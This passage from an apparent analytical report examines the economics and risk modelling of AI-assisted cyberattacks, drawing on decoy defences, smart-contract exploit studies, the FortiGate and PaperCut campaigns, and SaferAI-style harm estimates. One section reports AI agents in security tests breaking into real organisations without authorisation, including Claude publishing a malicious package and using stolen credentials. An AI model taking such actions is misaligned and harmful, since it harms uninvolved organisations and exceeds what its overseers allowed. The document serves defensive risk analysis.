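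Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because ordinary users have little reason to touch them. After each of 117 defended runs, Roh and colleagues had a harmless program follow links through the site, and their system never diverted it. But unlike real users, the program did not log in, search or upload anything. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. As companies give more of their own work to agents, decoy alarms may become less trustworthy.

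### Response times

Human defenders often respond far too slowly to an agent that repairs its code in seconds. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. When agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outside targets in July 2026, AISI noticed them through unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. It contained the incident in about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

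Automatic responses are much faster, although the times below do not all start from the same point.

| Response | Time measured | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| AI defender, second long exercise (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | From the attack reaching the network to full containment | 48 minutes |
| Diversion to a copy (Roh and colleagues) | From the start of the attack to diversion, median for ARTEX | 20 to 27 seconds |
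| Decoy login service (Ghifiardi) | From the attacker's login to the first refused request | 0.3 seconds |

Even 20 seconds can give an agent time to send many requests to the real site before it opens a decoy. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests in the 133 seconds before it opened one. The site survived because all those requests were for a page that did not exist.

When a system cuts off access within a second, nobody has time to check the alarm first, so every false alarm shuts out a legitimate user. Ghifiardi limited this disruption by blocking only the client that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. The block gives staff some time to investigate, but if nobody does, the attacker can try again when it expires.

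## When a low success rate is enough

An attacker who fails against one company can usually try another. If each attempt is cheap, the attacker can profit from an agent that fails almost every time. Whether the attacker does profit depends on the gain from a success, the cost of an attempt and the cost of checking which of the agent's claimed successes are real.

### The expected gain from an attempt

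Let *p* be the success rate per attempt, *G* the attacker's gain from a success and *c* the cost of an attempt. Let *f* be the share of attempts in which the agent claims to have succeeded, and *v* the cost of checking one claim. Then:

expected gain per attempt = *pG* − *c* − *fv*

Suppose, for illustration, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a success brings in $5,000, and checking a claim costs $50 of somebody's time. An attempt costs $0.70, which is what Raz and colleagues estimated for a run of their ransomware prototype.

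| Attempts in which the agent claims success | Checking cost per attempt | Expected gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Any share, if checking is free | $0 | $4.30 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $1.80 |
| 8.6% | $4.30 | $0 |
| 20% | $10.00 | −$5.70 |

The agent breaks in equally often in every row, and only the number of false claims differs. When it claims success in 5% of attempts, 49 of every 50 claims are false, but the attacker still makes money. At 20%, the attacker loses money. False claims can therefore protect victims, because someone has to spend time checking them.

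This protection disappears if a program can do the checking. At five cents a check, even the agent in the last row costs the attacker only one cent more per attempt. A program can check stolen passwords but can't judge the value of stolen documents, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. An agent's false claims therefore protect better against spies than against thieves who want passwords.

If checking is free, the attacker in this example breaks even at one success in about 7,100 attempts. But the formula gives an average, and an attacker can be unlucky. At a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts have a 37% chance of all failing, and 3,000 have a 5% chance. Those 3,000 attempts would cost $2,100, so an attacker may run out of suitable targets before running out of money.

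The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing the attack and the risk of arrest. Neither can be divided neatly among attempts, because a single mistake can expose the whole campaign.

### Herley's argument about scammers

This reasoning is older than language models. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why e-mail fraudsters tell a story that most people find laughable. A fraudster has to decide whom to pursue, and many of the people he chooses will never pay. Herley calls these people the attacker's false positives. The fraudster has the same problem as an intrusion detector that has to find 20 real intrusions among a million harmless events.

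Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of people or companies that an attack would work on. The attacker pursues a share *t* of these viable targets and a share *u* of the others. If a viable target brings in *G* after costs, and an attack on any other target wastes *C*, the attacker makes a profit when:

*t* / *u* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*C* / *G*)

The left side measures how well the attacker distinguishes viable targets from non-viable ones. At a value of 10, the attacker is ten times as likely to pursue a viable target as a non-viable one, and picking at random gives a value of 1. The table shows the value needed to break even with a gain of $5,000 when an attack takes $50 of human work and when it takes $0.70 of AI work. These costs are again illustrative.

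| Viable targets | Human work, $50 | AI work, $0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | Can attack everyone |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Can attack everyone |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 14 |

Herley shows that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number an attacker finds a thousandfold. The lower density alone accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 100 arises because the attacker has to skip viable victims who look too much like people who would waste the attacker's time.

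The absurd story puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, so the fraudster spends time mainly on people who may pay. If an agent could carry on the correspondence for a few cents, answering sceptics would cost little, and the fraudster could use a more plausible story that more people would answer.

Cheap labour also eases what Herley calls a "Catch-22". When victims are rare, an attacker must recognise them very accurately to find enough, but can learn to do so only by finding many. An attacker who pays $0.70 per attempt can afford to attack almost at random for a while and learn from the results.

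But the saving applies only to work the agent does. If a person must still spend an hour negotiating with each apparent victim or finding a buyer for the data, that hour counts towards *C*, and the attacker has to be selective again. The man in the OALABS case had 14 breached companies and no known income, so he may have been stuck on negotiating or finding a buyer.

### Theft from smart contracts

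A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency on a public ledger called a blockchain and moves it without anyone approving each transaction. Its code is often public, and a flaw can let an attacker withdraw money directly. Researchers can measure the terms of the formula by testing a theft on a private copy of the blockchain and counting the proceeds.

In a 2025 project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two flaws and wrote working exploits worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 agent, the cheaper of the two, cost $3,476 to run, or $1.22 per contract.

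GPT-5 therefore succeeded on 0.07% of contracts and made a simulated profit of $218, about eight cents for each contract it scanned. The profit depended on the larger of its two exploits, worth about $2,500, without which the scan would have lost nearly $2,300. With only two successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.25%.

Checking the exploits cost almost nothing because a program ran each one on a copy of the blockchain and counted it as a success only if the agent's balance rose by a set amount. If a person had checked the claims at $50 each, five false ones would have wiped out the profit.

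Xiao and colleagues also filtered the targets. Of the more than 9.4 million contracts that appeared on that blockchain in the six months before the test, they kept only recently traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Scanning all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. These filters are a cheap classifier in Herley's sense, and Xiao and colleagues expect better filters to lower the cost of finding each flaw.

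The low success rate mostly reflects how rare the flaws are. When the same group tried ten models on 405 contracts that criminals had already exploited, the models together broke into 207 of them (51%), with eight tries each. *CyberChainBench* (2026) reports that a newer agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 cases of this kind, at a cost of $2.39 per case. But somebody had already found a flaw in every one of these contracts, so the test leaves out the cost of searching the many contracts that have none.

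Attacks have probably become more profitable since Xiao and colleagues ran their scan. They found that, over about six months, the number of tokens successive Claude models needed to produce a successful exploit fell by roughly two thirds. If the cost of a scan fell as much, the profit per contract would rise from eight cents to about 90. However, they measured the saving on successful exploits, and most of the money went on scans that found nothing.

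### Cheap models and accurate ones

A less accurate model can cost less per successful exploit. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested six models twice on each of 36 contracts with known flaws. The table compares the most and least accurate models, and its last two rows divide the cost of a run by the success rate.

| | o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
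| Success rate per run | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Model fee per run | $3.59 | $0.03 |
| Cost per success, fee only | $6.62 | $0.20 |
| Cost per success with $3 overhead per run | $12.16 | $19.80 |

In model fees alone, each success costs about one thirtieth as much with the less accurate model as with the more accurate one. But the less accurate model becomes the more expensive one per success when each run also carries $3 of other costs, the overhead that Gervais and Zhou assume in their profit model. Low accuracy therefore saves money only if everything else an attempt needs is also cheap, including the computers, the target list and the checking.

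Gervais and Zhou estimate that if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender needs $60,000. At $3.59 a run and a 54.2% success rate, finding one exploit among such contracts costs about $6,600, which is close to their figure for the attacker. The tenfold gap would follow if a defender who reports a flaw earns a tenth of the money at risk, while an attacker takes all of it.

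This asymmetry is a reason to worry about an agent even if it is equally accurate for attackers and defenders. But it applies only to defenders who are outsiders searching for rewards. A contract's owner saves the whole sum by fixing a flaw, so the owner has as much reason as a thief to pay for a scan.

Proceeds are also more uneven than average gains suggest. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that Gervais and Zhou's agents took in simulation, and only o3-pro and o3 exploited it. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern among recent contracts, where two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. An agent that finds most flaws but misses the richest contract may therefore earn little.

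Speed matters too, because other attackers look for the same flaws. Gervais and Zhou compared the agents' running times with how long 19 real flaws had existed before somebody exploited them. The chance that o3-pro finds an exploit in time is 46.5% if it starts immediately, 27% after a day's delay and 21% after a week. In their summary, they report a steeper fall across models, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range leaves out the runs in which the agent never finds an exploit.

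The paper is also inconsistent about how much delay still leaves an attacker with a profit. In the text, o3-pro is still profitable after 30 days if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, but the chart's caption puts the requirement at six in 1,000. The caption fits the paper's assumptions better. At one in 1,000, a 21% chance of at most $20,000 is worth no more than $4.20 per contract scanned, and a scan costs over $6 with overhead.

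Xiao and colleagues saw this competition over two flaws that their agent found. Four days after the agent found one of them, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

### Weak firewalls in 55 countries

Attackers have used the same approach on ordinary networks, though few companies can be robbed as directly as a smart contract. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, or small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker had limited skill and used commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. The firewalls were exposed to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check.

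When this attacker met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one. This makes sense because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a failed attempt is evidence that the attacker cannot breach that target. According to AWS, the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest attacks, and they recorded patched software and closed ports in their own notes. They still obtained complete password databases from several organisations.

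AWS does not report how many firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate the success rate. It would be 10% if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls and 0.1% if they tried 600,000. The campaign would look much less skilful at the lower rate, but the harm to the owners of the 600 compromised firewalls would be the same.

Moderate defences may be enough to protect an individual company by making such an attacker choose another target, as long as easier targets remain. This protection would weaken if agents became cheap enough for attackers to keep attacking the harder targets too.

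### The PaperCut campaign

The attack on PaperCut servers in late summer 2026 is better documented. PaperCut is software that organisations, many of them schools, use to manage printing. Its maker published a security notice about two flaws on 27 August. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, reports that an attacker started working on the flaws four days later and broke into the first real server in just under four hours.

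The attacker then ran hundreds of agents, using OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counts at least 440 compromised servers, belonging to 395 organisations it could name.

The agents took passwords from 280 of the 440 servers (64%) and more sensitive system secrets from 147 (33%). They gained full control of the organisation's network in only 12 cases (3%). The attacker had not followed up on many of the victims when GreyNoise last looked, so the 3% is not the agents' success rate at taking over networks. Each of the 12 takeovers took between five minutes and just under two and a half hours.

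How often the agents failed is harder to establish. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examined files that the attacker had left on an open server. The first full run, on 1 September, had 517 targets, and a file from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause:

- in 161 cases the attack ran to its last step but did not produce the expected result;
- in 60 cases the agents' code ran on the server but failed to create an administrator account;
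- in 56 cases the server rejected a change to its settings;
- in 14 cases the connection timed out or something less common went wrong.

The 291 failures may not all have come from the run against 517 targets, so the 56% failure rate these figures imply is uncertain. The 517 targets also can't be combined with GreyNoise's 440 victims, because the target list kept changing. By 3 September, 367 of the 398 targets on one list had failed or were incomplete, but that list overstates the failure rate because the attacker regularly removed finished targets from it.

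Some of the "failures" were also break-ins. In the 60 cases where the code ran but created no account, the attacker was already running programs on the victim's server. Counting only the attacker's successes would leave these victims out.

Repetition mattered more than accuracy on the first try. Blackpoint Cyber found a program that could work on 200 targets at once and retry the unfinished ones up to 100 times. Between rounds the attacker, apparently with an AI assistant, sorted the failures by cause and corrected the code. One correction allowed the program to complete the attack on eight more targets. The attacker also ran low-effort tests to see which servers were reachable before starting the demanding part of the attack, the kind of filtering that follows from Herley's argument.

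False claims of success were also easy to correct here. One early test recorded a connection to a server before any connection existed, and a later version required proof. Blackpoint Cyber stresses that the project does not show fully autonomous hacking, since a person directed it and sometimes interrupted it.

The agents attacked so many servers that their mistakes added up along with their successes. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa, but by GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on that list. An error rate of about 5% would hardly matter in an attack on one company, but it did at this scale.

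### A campaign that found nothing

Many attempts do not help if the success rate is close to zero. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises a case in which an attacker's agent went after more than 460 targets and compromised none by itself. A person compromised the three confirmed victims using a different flaw. Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks security research group that investigated the case, still called the margin of failure narrow. Both of the agent's autonomous attacks failed because the targets required a login, and it would have got in if their settings had been looser.

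The 460 attempts were probably not independent, because the same attack can fail on every target that lacks the weakness it needs. In that case, the agent would also have failed against another thousand targets with the same settings. If the attempts had been independent, this result would be weak evidence about whether the agent was dangerous, because an agent with a 0.1% success rate fails all 460 attempts 63% of the time.

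The agent also made a mistake that affected the whole campaign. It started a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read the attacker's session logs and see the tools in use. Such an error harms the attacker far more than a failed attempt does, and an agent that works on hundreds of targets has more chances to make one.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

Rare successes also matter when no attacker is involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six of those runs. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake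 had left the connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would show no breach about 96% of the time, and the company might conclude that its tests were safe. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. In four of the six, the agent attacked the same organisation because its website shared a name with the fictional target. Other runs of that test could easily have gone wrong in the same way.

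A single run can also contain thousands of attempts. In one of the three incidents, the model could not reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others until it found a company with basic security faults. It broke into that company alone, a success rate of about 0.01%. Anthropic says the model stopped when it identified the company as real.

In another incident, a single success affected many victims. Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not chosen the company and did not know it existed.

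Two other organisations reported similar events in 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs (about 8% of runs). These figures do not show that the institute's agents were about 2,000 times as dangerous as Anthropic's.

The two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems, whereas an unsanctioned action need not succeed. Anthropic's total includes every reviewed run that could have reached the internet, although in many of them Claude may never have tried or had any reason to. For Google, no rate can be calculated because there is a number of companies but no number of runs. The models, tasks and safeguards also differed, and Anthropic had switched off the monitoring it uses for its public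 products.

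## From success rates to expected harm

How much damage attackers do in a year depends on more than how often an attack works. It also depends on how many people attack, how often each of them tries and how much the victims lose when an attack succeeds. Risk modellers multiply these quantities:

expected yearly harm = *A* × *n* × *p* × *H*

Here *A* is the number of attackers, *n* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* the success rate per attempt and *H* the victim's average loss from a successful attack.

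To estimate uplift, modellers calculate the product once for a world without AI and once for a world with it. In the invented example below, AI halves the success rate but lets each attacker make five times as many attempts.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 50 |
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 50 |
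| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $2 million | $5 million |

With five times as many attempts, the success rate would have to fall below 0.4% for AI to reduce the harm. The loss per success matters just as much. If AI led attackers to smaller victims and the average loss dropped to $40,000, the total would stay at $2 million.

The success rate has to be an average over attempts, not over attackers. Suppose half of the 100 attackers make two attempts each a year and succeed 5% of the time, while the other half make 18 attempts each and succeed 0.5% of the time. The average attacker makes ten attempts and has a success rate of 2.75%. Multiplying these averages by the number of attackers gives 27.5 successes a year, but the true figure is 9.5. AI could easily produce this pattern, because attackers who can try thousands of targets have less reason to choose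 them carefully.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this product to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of the main contributors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management. The team chose the attacks by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

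| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Extortion with stolen data; sale of stolen passwords |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Flooding a company's service with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Leading state hacking institution | Sabotage of a regional power company; sabotage of a large one |
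| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

For each scenario, they first estimated the harm without AI. To find the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access, moving to other machines and taking data out.

An attacker can often carry out a tactic by more than one technique, and the scenarios combine techniques in three ways. Take two independent techniques that work 40% and 30% of the time:

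- with AND, the attacker needs both, so the tactic succeeds 12% of the time;
- with OR, either is enough and the attacker can try both, which gives 58%;
- with CHOICE, either is enough but the attacker can try only one, which gives 35% if attackers pick each equally often.

The number of attackers is itself estimated in several steps. For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that roughly a third were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

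Each group is estimated to make about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying by the estimated number of groups gives a central figure of 2,000 attempts a year, with a low of 75 and a high of 20,000. This range is already wide before the effect of AI is estimated.

### Estimates tied to benchmark scores

Murray and colleagues then linked the terms of the product to what AI can do, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 47 tasks built on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and in this study the AI had to find the flaw. An expert imagines that criminals have an AI that can solve a given task and every easier one, then estimates the terms, such as the number of attackers and how often a step would succeed.

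AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from OpenAI's o3 model running in Codex, which found five of the 47 flaws with three tries at each. In their ranking from easiest to hardest, these five tasks were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113, and found that the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks have nearly the same sum. They therefore treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

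Converting success rates to expected harm leaves out the unevenness that makes an unreliable agent hard to judge. An agent that occasionally finds a very difficult flaw but misses most of the easy ones may need a different number of attempts than one that reliably finds the easy ones, and may do a different amount of damage.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The nine considered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

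A Bayesian network connects the estimates in a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores influence the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of each step and the loss, which together determine the yearly harm. The probability of each step is the chance that it succeeds if the previous step has succeeded.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each term from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of estimates for yearly harm. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, which preserves any correlation between that expert's answers. For example, someone who expects many attackers may also expect large losses.

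### Results for AI in late 2025

Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. Estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies.

The simulated experts attributed the two falls partly to the AI's errors, which they argued would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is plausible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

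The formula Murray and colleagues use for quantities such as the number of attackers shows how large this effect can be:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest possible number of attackers is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. Lowering the averages for attackers, attempts and losses by this same proportion would lower estimated harm by 59%, even with the best guesses unchanged. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI's errors protect large companies or weapons manufacturers.

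No single term accounted for the increases. AI raised the probability of success in every scenario except data extortion and espionage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. The simulated experts thought limited infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police would restrict attempts. The PaperCut campaign suggests they overestimated these constraints, since its attacker's successful break-ins alone were more than double the 200 attempts a year that SaferAI thought most likely for a ten-person ransomware group.

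Human and simulated experts can be compared only in the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in harm more than ten times as large. If the human experts are right and the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, those scenarios understate the harm. But nobody knows the true values, so the human experts may be wrong.

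Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they consider the results useful for comparing risks and seeing whether those risks are rising or falling.

AI can also now solve nearly all the tasks in at least one of the two benchmarks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the best Cybench score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark because it leaves so little room for improvement. If that score covers all 42 tasks in SaferAI's ranking, it amounts to about 39 tasks, and the hardest Cybench task in the calculation ranks 38th. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model SaferAI used for its Cybench estimates, had solved 55% of a 37-task version.

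Anterola and colleagues list a best BountyBench result of five tasks out of 47. This matches o3's 2025 score, so it probably reflects a lack of newer tests rather than stalled progress. SaferAI's results for "current" AI are therefore about a year old. Its estimates were considerably higher for an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

### Attacks that stop halfway

For an error-prone agent, the most important simplification is that each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. In SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, the attacker must both steal and encrypt data. An agent that copies a company's customer records but fails to encrypt anything counts as having done no harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out partial theft.

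A better calculation adds up the harm at every point where an attack may stop:

expected harm per attempt = sum of [P(attack stops at point *i*) × *H*ᵢ]

Here *H*ᵢ is the total harm done by the time the attack reaches point *i*. In the opening example, AI-assisted attacks succeeded 1% of the time. Suppose the agent gets in 20% of the time, steals data in half of those cases and encrypts files in 10% of the cases where it has stolen data. Multiplying these rates gives the same 1%.

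| Where the attack stops | Probability | Harm by then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before getting in | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| After getting in | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| After stealing data | 9% | $40,000 | $3,600 |
| After encrypting files | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $5,100 |

The all-or-nothing method counts only the $1,000 in the fourth row, so it estimates $5 million of harm over the example's 5,000 attempts instead of $25.5 million.

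Counting partial harm also changes the comparison with attacks that don't use AI. Suppose human attackers get in 10% of the time, steal data in half of those cases and then encrypt files in 40% of those thefts. They complete 2% of attacks, as in the opening example, and cause an average of $3,450 of harm per attempt, or $3.45 million over their 1,000 attempts. AI then multiplies harm by 7.4 instead of 2.5, because the agent is better than people at the early steps and worse at the last one. For an agent with the opposite strengths, counting partial harm could make the increase smaller.

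The choice of method also affects which defence looks best. In the all-or-nothing calculation, halving the agent's success rate at theft is as useful as halving its success rate at encryption. When partial harm counts, halving success at theft reduces expected harm by 40%, while halving success at encryption reduces it by only 6%.

The stopping points should also distinguish between encrypted files that a victim can recover and those that nobody can. Losing the key, as JADEPUFFER's agent did, leaves the probability of encryption unchanged but raises the loss.

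Murray and colleagues defend the simpler method because it needs fewer estimates and is less likely to build speculative detail into the result. Their existing figures cannot go directly into the longer formula because they do not show where an attack would stop. An attacker may use one tactic several times, and each probability covers all of those uses together. Experts would have to estimate a probability for each stage in order, along with the loss at that stage.

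### A worldwide estimate

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common measure of dangerous hacking ability because AI companies define it differently. They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten simulated attacks in April 2026, and that the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so no cyber rule applied.

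Like SaferAI, they separate the volume of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success, but they make different choices.

| | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of attacks | Attackers times attempts per attacker | A single figure |
| Source of estimates | Human experts for one scenario, simulated experts for eight | Their own assumptions, without ranges |
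| Measure of AI ability | Tasks in Cybench and BountyBench | Full completions of a 32-step simulated attack |
| Harm per success | Can change with AI | Stays the same |
| Access to the AI | Attackers have full access | Depends on how the company releases it |
| Result | Nine separate estimates | One worldwide total |

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, choosing figures that add up to the total. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and a loss of $4 million each time. They then assume that AI as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, which succeed 60% of the time and add $12 billion in losses. If anyone could use the AI through a public service, losses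 from all ten kinds of attack would rise by $67.9 billion a year.

These figures count only the extra attempts, although the general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it. If the 50,000 existing attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the increase for this kind of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change for all six kinds of attack where AI has the higher success rate would raise the worldwide figure to about $164 billion.

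Counting only extra attempts also means that AI can never reduce the estimated harm. In the opening example, this approach would keep the original 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate and add 4,000 at 1%. The total would be $6 million instead of $5 million, because the AI's lower success rate would not apply to the original attempts.

The 60% success rate is also uncertain because it comes from six completions in ten trials, which are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Multiplying the step probabilities from SaferAI's scenario for ransomware against small companies gives only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues note this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. The two figures describe different attacks, and success on a simulated network does not directly measure success against real companies. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

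The total changes so little because 73% of it comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks that need little skill. By the same method, even an AI that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion. This fits the view that unreliable AI does most of its harm through volume. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the figures that produce this result, so it is not independent evidence for that view.

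Anterola and colleagues also estimate how the harm would change with different kinds of release. Publishing the model's files for anyone to download would double it, while checking users' identities and monitoring them could cut it by more than 99%. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access. They treat this as a target for auditors, because no measurements support their assumptions about how well each safeguard works.

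Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards applies when a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of these dollar figures. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a statistical range for that rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to be above zero. But a single completion always puts it above zero, so the rule doesn't prevent this. It would if it required at least two completions, or a lower end above some small positive rate.

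### Few experts, changing attacks and rare disasters

Nine experts are too few to settle how large these risks are. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, more than three quarters of the human experts' simulated values lay below the average, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. Replacing one or two of the experts could have changed the result considerably.

Murray and colleagues reply that no data directly link benchmark scores to real harm. Controlled experiments are expensive, could not realistically test top state spies and cannot measure AI that doesn't exist yet. The nuclear industry relies on expert judgement for similar reasons, and published numbers let critics identify exactly which estimate they dispute. This is a good argument for making such estimates, but not a reason to think the totals are accurate.

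Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware gang Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly only steals it. A scenario that requires both would leave out a growing share of such attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that they will have to keep revising and replacing their scenarios. In their general methodology, they present tying risk to benchmark scores as a way to keep the estimates useful as AI improves. The need for revision weakens this advantage, because the same score may imply a different amount of harm once criminals or their victims have changed what they do.

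Neither group includes the benefits of AI for defenders in its main estimates. Murray and colleagues leave them out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, or to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it. They conclude that public access would still cause more than $1 billion in added harm unless AI also helped stop skilled intrusions. AI may well do this, since AI defenders kept attacking agents out altogether in some of the tests on simulated networks.

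Finally, an average can hide rare and very large losses. The 50 successful attacks in the opening example might consist of 49 that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $4.51 million. The average is still $100,000. If each successful attack independently has a one in 50 chance of being the expensive kind, about 36% of years will have no expensive attack. Harm in those years will be about $500,000, a tenth of the expected $5 million. Anyone who checks the estimate against such a year will think it far too high.

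The ranges in SaferAI's simulations describe uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Being 90% confident that the average exceeds $1 billion is different from expecting more than $1 billion of damage in nine years out of ten. SaferAI presents its general methodology as supporting both kinds of statement, but its cyber scenarios support only statements about the average.

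Murray and colleagues agree that experts cannot easily account for extreme losses when they estimate an average. They suggest estimating these losses separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. That calculation would also have to account for simultaneous losses, because agents can exploit the same flaw in hundreds of organisations at once, as they did in the PaperCut campaign.

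## How to measure the threat from an unreliable agent

Estimates of expected harm depend on the agent's success rate, which depends on how the tester counts successes. If an agent breaks into a test network in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester can correctly report its score as 30% for a single attempt, 83% for at least one success in five attempts, or 0.2% for success in all five.

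A company that buys an agent to process invoices has to find and correct every mistake, so it wants an agent that is right almost every time. An attacker can often ignore the failures and use the one attempt that worked, so a score designed for the company makes the agent look less dangerous than it is. On a well-guarded network, the same score can make the agent look more dangerous than it is, because an intruder that opens a decoy folder may not get a second try, while an office assistant that opens the wrong folder can just open the right one.

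### One success in five, or five out of five

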